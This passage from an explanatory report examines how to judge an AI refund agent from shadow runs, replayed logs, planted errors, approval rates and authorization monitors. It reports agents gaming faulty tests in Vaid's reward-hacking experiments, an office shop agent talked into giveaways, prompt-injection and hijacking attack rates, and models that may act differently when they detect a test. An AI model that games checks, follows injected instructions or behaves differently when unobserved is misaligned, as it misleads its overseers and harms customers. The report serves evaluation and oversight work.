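Statisticians can sometimes estimate such a missing outcome from cases in which the incumbent did what the agent would have done. Suppose staff received 1,000 similar claims for missing parcels, paid 800 and refused 200, and the agent would have refused them all. Of the 200 refused customers, 30 disputed the charge. If staff chose whom to refuse more or less at random, we can multiply the 30 disputes by five to estimate that refusing all 1,000 claims would have led to 150 disputes.

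This method is called importance sampling, and for tasks with several steps its formula is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{staff}}(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

N is the number of logged cases and R is the result of each case, such as 1 for a dispute and 0 otherwise. The action a is the one staff took at step t, and h is everything known at that point. Each fraction divides the agent's probability of taking that action by the staff's. The example has one step, so a refusal has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a payment has a weight of 0/0.8 = 0.

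The formula works only if staff sometimes take every action that the agent might take in the same situation, which is called the overlap condition. If staff always pay a certain kind of claim, the log holds no refusals to reweight. Staff who follow their rules consistently therefore leave little evidence about any other rule. The retailer also has to know why staff chose as they did. If staff refused the 200 claims that sounded dishonest over the phone, and nobody recorded the calls, the other 800 customers might be much more likely to dispute a refusal than those 200 were.

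The method fails on long tasks because it multiplies the fractions from every step. If the agent is 10% more likely than staff to take each logged action, the weight after 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.005. A few heavily weighted cases then largely determine the estimate. For this reason, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls importance sampling impractical for agents that work over many turns.

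The problem is worse when the agent writes text. Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that a language model can write almost anything, so the system that produced the log had almost no chance of writing what the new agent would write. An employee will rarely have sent the exact email the agent would send. The retailer could instead sort emails into a few types, such as refusals and requests for a photo, and compare the types. This restores the overlap between the log and the agent's choices, but it assumes that a curt refusal and a polite one have the same effect on customers.

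Liu and colleagues propose learning a model of the environment from old logs and letting the new agent act inside it. Their method ranked agents more accurately than the older estimators. But the retailer would again be relying on a simulator, and they acknowledge that the model's errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

### Forked coding runs

Gonuguntla also tested how quickly a log becomes useless when a different model takes over. The August 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. A small language model and a larger one tried to fix the bugs by typing commands, with a limit of 50 steps. Gonuguntla stopped runs 30% and 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files as they stood then, and had the other model continue. As a control, the original model also continued each run from the same point, because a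 model can take a different path the second time by chance.

After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the logged one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% for the controls. A test that replayed the log would have scored 92% to 97% of the later decisions against situations that never arose. The study compared the exact text of commands, so some of these differences may have had no practical effect.

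Gonuguntla then used the logs to predict whether each switched run would fix its bug. The predictions matched the live result 97% to 100% of the time, but this was easy because nearly every run failed. Either the prediction or the live run showed a success in only five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five, missing three real successes and forecasting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

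Five events are too few to estimate how often replay would mislead an operator. The models were also weak, solving at most 3% of the bugs in their ordinary runs, and current agents do far better. The finding that paths diverge is much more secure, because it is based on 717 pairs of forks and appeared in all six sets of runs.

The smaller model's control forks departed from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of cases, at a setting that many people expect to make output repeatable. A retailer that runs its agent once per request may therefore have seen only one of several things the agent could have done.

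### A household robot

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) examines robots that learn a household's routine and fetch or put away objects without being asked. Earlier researchers had tested such robots against fixed records of what people did. Patel and Chernova instead ran two of the earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, in a simulated home where the robot's actions took effect. One simulated user followed a script and picked up objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other used a language model to decide whether to accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object elsewhere.

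The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine what share of the robot's actions were useful with what share of the useful work it did.

| Method | Fixed records | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |
| Oracle that knows the user's next moves | not tested | 0.651 | 0.617 |

With the language-model user, STREAK created a net 160 extra actions for every 100 the user would normally have taken. Retraining every five days on the combined record of the user's and the robot's actions did not prevent the collapse. In a test with the scripted user, leaving out the robot actions that the user had rejected lowered the net share of actions saved by 14.3 percentage points.

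Even the oracle, a robot that knew the future, scored only about as well in the simulated home as the two methods had scored offline, partly because it could not get ahead of several moves made at once. High scores were therefore harder to get in the simulated home, which explains some of the two methods' drop and makes it slightly less dramatic. The results also depend heavily on the simulated user. STREAK saved 20% of the scripted user's actions on balance, although it disturbed another 48%, and no real people took part. The results are good evidence that offline scores overstated these methods, but they give only a rough idea of how much the methods would annoy a real household.

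### Driving benchmarks

Self-driving researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, a model plans a path from a moment in a recorded drive, and the test scores the path, but the car never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop tests could rank planners in opposite orders. The study used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores planners from 0 to 100. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop. A small learned planner scored 86 in open loop and 54 in closed loop. The learned planner's only inputs were the car's own motion and the centre line of its lane, so it had no information about other vehicles.

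Dauner and colleagues' own planner shows that an open-loop score may have little to do with how well a planner drives. It scored 92 in closed loop but only 42 in open loop. They then added a learned component that adjusted the plan beyond its first two seconds. The open-loop score rose to 84, but the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds.

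These open-loop scores measure how closely a planner matches the human driver, much as an agreement rate does. A planner loses points for choosing a different lane, even a good one. A low agreement rate in shadow can therefore be as misleading as a high one.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether better open-loop measures would predict closed-loop driving. They compared published results using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two measures rank models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Across seven models, the distance between the planned and the human path did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance. They report a ρ of −0.36, while the values in their table give about −0.14, which leads to the same conclusion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and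 colleagues (2026), also treats path distance alone as limited evidence of safe driving.

The score used by a newer benchmark, NAVSIM, correlated much better with closed-loop driving, with a ρ of 0.90 across eight models. It measures whether the planned path would cause a collision or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. According to Wang and colleagues, it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for slowness and ran out of time. The progress part of the score alone had a ρ of 0.83, while the collision part had a ρ of only 0.45 because nearly all the models scored above 98 on it.

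The comparison covers only eight models, which differ in size, sensors and training data, and their closed-loop scores vary by about five points between runs. Still, it suggests that operators should give more weight to whether the agent's action would have been acceptable than to whether a person would have done the same. This is a reason to prefer the adjudicated error rate to the agreement rate.

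Even a good ranking doesn't predict how well any model will drive. Gao and colleagues tested four models that scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, 86% to 95% of the models' plans succeeded under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of the turns.

In one of those simulators, the four models ranked by turns passed in exactly the reverse of their NAVSIM order. The model that passed the most turns had an advantage, because its developers had already worked with that simulator. In another simulator, the model with the highest NAVSIM score came first.

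The failures often began with a small change. Gao and colleagues rotated the simulated car by 4 degrees as it entered junctions that three models normally handled. Rotating it in the direction that caused more failures for each model made 18% to 32% of the turns fail. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

### Evidence in favour of open-loop tests

The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from the self-driving company Waymo. The researchers trained models of the same design on about 447,000 hours of driving, varying the model's size and the amount of computation. With more computation, the models predicted recorded drives better, and failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell along a similar curve. The researchers conclude that open-loop performance can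 be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

The Waymo team attributes its disagreement with earlier studies to what those studies compared. Dauner and colleagues compared planners with different designs and training goals, and any of these differences could affect one score without the other. The Waymo team changed only the scale and adjusted every model to drive about equally assertively. Its closed-loop test somewhat favoured imitation, because it counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

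The retailer should therefore be able to trust shadow results more when it compares two similar versions of one agent. If the new version makes fewer adjudicated errors than the old one on the same requests, it will probably also make fewer when it acts. Comparing agents from two vendors this way provides weaker evidence, and neither comparison gives the error rate to expect in live use.

### When shadow results should carry over

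Short tasks are the safest. With one step, T²ε equals ε, so compounding adds no errors. Deciding whether to refund a shirt in the wrong size is usually a one-step task. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation also avoided compounding because it forecast only a single reply. With three steps and a 1% error rate, the worst case is 0.09 wrong steps per task, compared with 0.03 if errors were independent.

Feedback can make an agent fail even in short tasks if each decision affects later ones. Customers may learn which claims the agent pays, and a large trading order moves the price at which the trader buys. Patel and Chernova prove that, ignoring the drift caused by the robot's errors, offline evaluation would be exact if people never changed their goals in response to the robot. The refund agent comes close to meeting this condition when it handles wrong sizes, because few people will order the wrong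 size to exploit it.

Reviewers also need to be able to check the result without carrying out the action. They can settle the shirt request from the order record, the photo and the policy. But no record can show whether a goodwill payment of 20 dollars would have kept an angry customer, so shadow mode provides little evidence about an agent that decides such payments.

The camera dispute does badly on all of these points because it takes several messages, each reply affects the next, and a refusal might end in a formal complaint or in nothing. The retailer could still use its shadow evidence by giving the agent a smaller job. Employees could keep questioning the customer and collecting the photos, leaving the agent only the final decision to pay or refuse. The agent would then still start from situations that employees created, as it did in shadow.

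## What changes make an agent's track record out of date?

An agent that only refunds shirts in the wrong size has little chance of being misled by its own earlier actions, but its track record can still go out of date. The retailer might change the form that customers fill in, fraudsters might discover the agent, or the vendor might replace the model. These changes come from outside, so even a good closed-loop test won't show their effects unless someone thought to include them.

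### A kidney model on live patients

*The silent trial* describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage. The model predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its developers in Toronto had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and set aside a random fifth for testing. From August to December 2020, they ran the model silently on new patients.

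The table gives three measures. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans set aside from the old data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
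| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images re-saved | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The model flagged every kidney in the first silent trial, so it would have scored perfectly on a gate that only required it to miss no obstructions.

The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.84. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and kidney side raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

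This repair was incomplete because the model still flagged about three-quarters of the unobstructed kidneys. The researchers then retrained it on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 more scans. The AUROC recovered fully, but specificity remained lower than on the original data.

The clinic could have noticed the fault long before it knew which infants needed surgery. The model's scores on the old data imply that it flagged roughly 40% of those scans, so a jump to 100% was a clear warning. The retailer can likewise track the share of claims the refund agent would pay, along with features of its inputs such as file types, missing fields and message length. If a courier changes the format of its delivery photos and the agent's approvals jump overnight, engineers can investigate before reviewers have judged any cases.

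### Attackers who arrive later

A fraudster gains nothing by fooling an agent in shadow mode, so the shadow log will contain few attacks written for a model, such as instructions hidden in an attached receipt, though it will contain some of the lies people tell staff. Once the agent can make payments, fraudsters have a reason to write such attacks. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that fraudsters now only need to fool the AI that people ask for help.

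A good record can also depend on who is testing the agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent based on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, staff "immediately tried to get it to misbehave" and talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks in the second phase, but Anthropic also gives some credit to the customers, who had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

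Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the shop. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima carried, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes". The reporters tested the setups from both phases, so the newer one may not account for all the giveaways. Still, the agent's record in the office was a poor predictor of how it would handle people who tried new approaches.

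Public competitions give some idea of how often attacks work. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, reports more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them worked, or about 3%.

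If the same 3% applied to the refund agent and its shadow month contained ten such attacks, there would be a 74% chance that all ten failed and the log looked clean. With 1,000 attacks a month in live use, about 30 would succeed. The true rate could be very different, since the competition involved expert attackers and older models, but the retailer couldn't determine it from a log with ten attacks.

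Attacks may also become more common over time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious hidden instructions on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google explains that these instructions are hard to count because many matches came from research papers and articles about such attacks.

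The retailer can fill the gap by planting attacks, which is safe in shadow mode. A fixed list of old attacks won't be enough, because real adversaries tailor their techniques to the target, as CAISI notes. The retailer should hire people who can adapt to the agent's answers, and replace them when they run out of ideas. It should also count their attempts and successes separately, as it does with severe errors.

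### Agents that see one another's work

The retailer might later add a second agent that follows up with couriers and a third that handles gift cards, with all three reading and writing the same case files. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how shared work can affect agents that behave well alone. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid registered each design and its predictions in advance.

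Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

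That comparison probably overstates the effect, because cheats would appear first on the problems where agents were most likely to cheat. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record. One accepted cheat in the planted record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the same model, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. The 44% starting rate probably came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So a small edit to the instructions can also make a lone agent's track record out of date.

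Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but when it came afterward, 82% of agents still cheated.

The effect varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody knows whether refund agents would copy a skipped courier check as readily.

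The models' weights never changed during these experiments. The solo record was accurate for an agent working alone, but it poorly predicted what the same model would do in a team. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. The retailer could do this by including the shared case files in the shadow test and planting a few cases that another agent paid without opening the courier's record. A rule that checks the order of tool calls would then show whether the refund agent starts skipping the lookup too.

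### Permission after the agent changes

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a permission should survive a change in the agent or its circumstances. They call this authorization continuity. They treat the agent as the model plus its instructions, memory, tools and other surrounding software. The table lists their six classes of change, with examples from the refund case.

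| Class of change | Refund example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The vendor replaces the model | Test the agent again; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | The payment tool gains a bank-transfer option | Work out again what the agent can do; cut permissions or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent passes courier claims to a helper agent | Limit the helper to its own subtask |
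| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting emails to sending them | Tie permissions to the phase and put a gate before the next one |
| Trust context | The agent saves a customer's email as a rule in its memory | Track where the rule came from; review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | An engineer switches off the log of tool calls | Block actions; allow such changes only from outside the agent |

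The classes overlap because a saved email also changes the agent's control state. A change of phase is the easiest to miss because the agent can stay the same. When the refund agent moves from drafting emails to sending them, it may keep the same model, instructions and tools, but its mistakes now reach customers.

When the retailer issues a grant, it sets an effect ceiling, the agent's starting permissions, and a list of the kinds of change after which the grant may remain valid. Zhang and Zhang call this list the transition envelope. Suppose the ceiling is refunds of up to 1,000 dollars to the card used for the purchase. The agent starts with permission to issue refunds under 50 dollars, and the envelope allows corrections to the policy's wording but not a new model.

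Before each protected action, a monitor outside the agent checks every change since the retailer issued the grant. If the vendor has replaced the model, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the next refund is only 10 dollars. Otherwise it checks that the action fits the agent's current permissions. These can shrink at any time but can grow only when evidence meets a condition in the grant. The monitor also trims any proposed permissions so that they stay within the ceiling B:

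$$P_t=P_t^{\text{prop}}\cap B$$

A proposal to allow refunds of up to 5,000 dollars would therefore give the agent a limit of 1,000.

Zhang and Zhang use these rules to prove that no change in the agent can extend its effects beyond a ceiling that the user issued. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor sees in a request for action a, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that the action really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. Then

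$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a_t)\subseteq\mathrm{Req}(a_t)\subseteq P_t\subseteq B$$

The monitor trims the permissions to fit within the ceiling and refuses any request that falls outside those permissions. The theorem assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that helper agents also stay within a ceiling issued by the user.

It also assumes that an action never does more than its request shows, which may be the hardest condition to meet. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The monitor approves a local test run, but the results go to an outside server. A payment company could cause the same problem by changing its refund command to also issue a voucher.

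Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's decisions are correct. An agent that paid 900 dollars on every request would stay within the ceiling. The fuller version of the model also caps the number of protected actions, which would at least limit the total loss.

The paper also limits what an agent can earn through good performance. If the retailer raises the agent's limit whenever complaints stay low, the agent could keep complaints low by paying everyone. When an agent can produce the evidence used to raise its limit, the only guarantee is the ceiling on that limit. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. The retailer can still use complaint rates to decide how much to allow below the ceiling, as long as it doesn't treat them as protection against an attacker.

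Zhang and Zhang don't measure how often grants become stale in practice, and they leave the choice of ceiling to the operator. They also acknowledge that a vendor may hide a model change, which may leave the monitor with nothing to react to.

### How much evidence to keep after an update

Hidden changes are a concern because providers update models without renaming them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the infrastructure may be the cause. But a model's output can vary between runs without any update, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

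Even when an update is announced, a better average score can hide new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models and counted "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, each old version solved between 43 and 125 of the problems they analysed, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those.

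Larger models may regress less often, but the refund agent could still regress. Its error rate would fall from 6% to 5% if an update corrected 400 of its 600 errors and introduced 300 new ones. If most of the new errors concerned gift returns, the retailer should withdraw permission for that action class despite the lower overall error rate. Sheng and Lu found no single warning signal that worked across all tasks and updates, so the retailer can't rely on one signal to find the new errors.

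*Recursive Governance* (2026) requires suspending an agent at every new model version, discarding its old baseline and reinstating it only after a new validation. Agents in the top two tiers get no exceptions. This is safe, but it discards a lot of evidence that took a lot of work to collect.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a way to count part of a self-driving vehicle's record after its driving conditions change. In its example, a vehicle has driven through winter without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how much this counts for summer. The assessor starts 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits these figures.

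After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter evidence, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the agent's failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

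The retailer can't use this exchange rate, because the example changes the season but not the vehicle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions earlier work on changed vehicles, but that work relies on assumptions about improvement that are hard to defend for a language model because of negative flips. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warned that uncertainty about a change often outweighs the information in old data.

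The retailer can keep much more of its evidence if it uses the old cases to test the new model. The 6% error rate describes the old model, but the new model can decide the same 10,000 requests, and its decisions can be checked against the reviewers' verdicts. Zhou recommends keeping a frozen set of core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompts, retrieval system or main documents change.

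*RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of cases from changed conditions and a simple measure of drift:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

g is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as paying or escalating, so D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. Some of those changes will be improvements, but reviewers should look at all of them. D doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as paying 60 dollars where the policy allows 54.

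The retailer should also run the old version twice, to find out how often its decisions change without an update. If the two runs differ on 2% of requests, a D of 2.5% is only weak evidence that the update changed the agent's decisions.

### When the actions become real

A model that can tell its actions have no effect may behave differently once they do. GPT-5.2 rarely identified replayed chats as tests, but artificial tool replies might reveal to a model that it is in a shadow run. The agent's record could therefore mislead even if the model, the inputs and the customers all stayed the same. A longer shadow run wouldn't help, because its payments wouldn't be real either.

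The retailer should treat the first live weeks as a new test, with small sums and frequent review. It can compare the agent's live decisions with the ones the agent made on similar requests in shadow mode. If they differ and the inputs don't explain why, the retailer should demote the agent while someone investigates. The effect ceiling limits the damage in the meantime, whatever the cause.

### Checks during live operation

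Some of these changes affect only a few customers, so the retailer needs results by subgroup. The kidney researchers broke down their second silent trial by sex, side of swelling, ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where they could measure it, but some groups were tiny. Patients with swelling in both kidneys had only one obstructed kidney among them, and the model detected it, so sensitivity for that group was 100%. Specificity ranged from 48% for swelling on the left to 60% for swelling on the right.

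Suppose 2% of the refund requests come from apartment blocks, and the agent's error rate on them is 12%, twice its average. A random sample of 500 requests would contain about ten from apartment blocks, and the agent would have a 28% chance of getting all ten right. But the whole month contains only about 200 such requests, so reviewers could check every one. They would expect to find 24 errors, compared with 12 if the agent's error rate on these requests matched its average.

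The retailer also needs a record of what it tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, system prompts, decoding settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as parts of the tested system. If the retailer logs changes to the parts it controls and runs the same few requests every day, it has some chance of noticing when the vendor changes the rest.

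After an announced model update, the old version can keep making the real decisions while the new one runs in shadow. The old version is then the incumbent, and reviewers adjudicate as they did in the first shadow run. This only works if the vendor keeps the old version available until the shadow run ends, so the retailer should require this in its contract. If the old version is withdrawn sooner, staff will have to take the work back until the run is finished.

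## What do human approvals in propose-only operation prove?

Once the retailer has fixed some of the faults found in the shadow run, it can let the refund agent draft real payments and emails, with an employee approving each one. Suppose the employees correct 1.2% of the drafts in the first month and approve the rest unchanged. That figure depends on both how often the agent makes mistakes and how often the employees catch them, so it should not be taken as the agent's error rate. An employee may approve a draft because it is right or because they missed an error.

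### From corrections to errors

If reviewers never change a correct draft, then

$$c = e \times s$$

where c is the observed correction rate, e is the agent's error rate, and s is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The retailer's log shows only c, and very different agents can produce the same value.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Correction rate | Drafts approved while wrong |
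|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 30% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 12% | 10% | 1.2% | 10.8% |

To find s, the retailer can slip drafts with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer approves one of these drafts, software has to stop it before it reaches the customer.

Suppose the retailer plants 30 errors and the reviewers catch nine, or 30%. The agent's error rate is then about 1.2% divided by 0.3, or 4%. About 400 of 10,000 drafts are wrong. Reviewers correct 120 of them, and the other 280 go out with an employee's approval. Such a low catch share is plausible because, in the shadow-run example, staff working alone made the same decision as the agent in 400 of its 600 errors, and they would presumably have approved those drafts too.

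On the same figures, removing the reviewers would raise the number of wrong decisions reaching customers from 280 a month to 400. That may be acceptable if the 120 errors they now correct mostly involve small sums, but not if they include most of the 900-dollar payments to fraudsters. The retailer should therefore plant severe errors as a separate group and calculate the share of them that reviewers catch.

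Thirty planted errors are too few to estimate the catch share precisely. The 95% confidence interval for nine caught out of 30 runs from about 17% to 48%, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.2%, and between 1.3% and 6% of drafts would be going out with errors. With 300 planted errors and the same catch share, the range for the error rate would narrow to about 3% to 5%.

Reviewers also sometimes change a draft that was right. If 40 of the 120 corrections were unnecessary, the estimated error rate falls from 4% to 2.7%, so someone also has to check whether a sample of the corrections were needed. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimated share of errors caught will be too high, and the agent will look more accurate than it is. The shadow log is a good source of realistic mistakes because reviewers have already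 identified hundreds of them.

### Permission prompts

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the commonly quoted figure that users approve 93% of these prompts, and attributes it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

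Neither rate shows that users were careless, since a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. But Anthropic also ran what amounts to a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

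If refund reviewers tired in the same way while the agent's error rate stayed at 4%, their correction rate would fall from about 0.7% to 0.2%. The agent would appear to make less than a third as many errors as before, even though it had not improved. A falling correction rate alone is therefore weak grounds for promoting the agent.

The 13.6% may not apply to other reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Some of the decline over a session could also reflect which testers remained, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

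Older research gives a reason to expect such results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An employee who approves drafts between phone calls is working under this condition, as is a safety driver in a self-driving car who is busy with something else.

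Reviewers also seem to examine large decisions more carefully than small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted. Still, users who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them, so the retailer may learn more by asking reviewers to approve a whole case at once than by asking them to approve the lookup, the payment and the email separately.

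The formula is also easy to misapply. Dividing the 3% by 13.6% would imply that 22% of Claude Code's commands are dangerous, which is absurd. Users reject commands for many reasons, but the test planted only dangerous ones. The retailer should ask reviewers to record why they changed each draft. It should then compare each kind of correction with planted errors of the same kind.

### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

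Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

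Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs their attention. On this reading, users have come to trust the agent through experience and have learned what to check. Data from Anthropic's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent also provides some of the supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

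The figures also fit habituation, in which users get tired of the prompts and turn them off. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it at the prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users objected to fewer actions overall. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

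The study can't show which explanation is right because it didn't measure how many bad actions each group let through. Both probably hold, for different people. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the task up and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. Knowing the subject may therefore help a reviewer more than long experience with the agent. The retailer could check this by comparing the catch share of experienced refund staff with that of newer employees who have only ever reviewed drafts.

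### When software does the approving

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by replacing most approval prompts with automated checks. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks each action before it runs, unless the action is on a list of safe ones or only edits files within the project. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reasons about them. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

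The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption.

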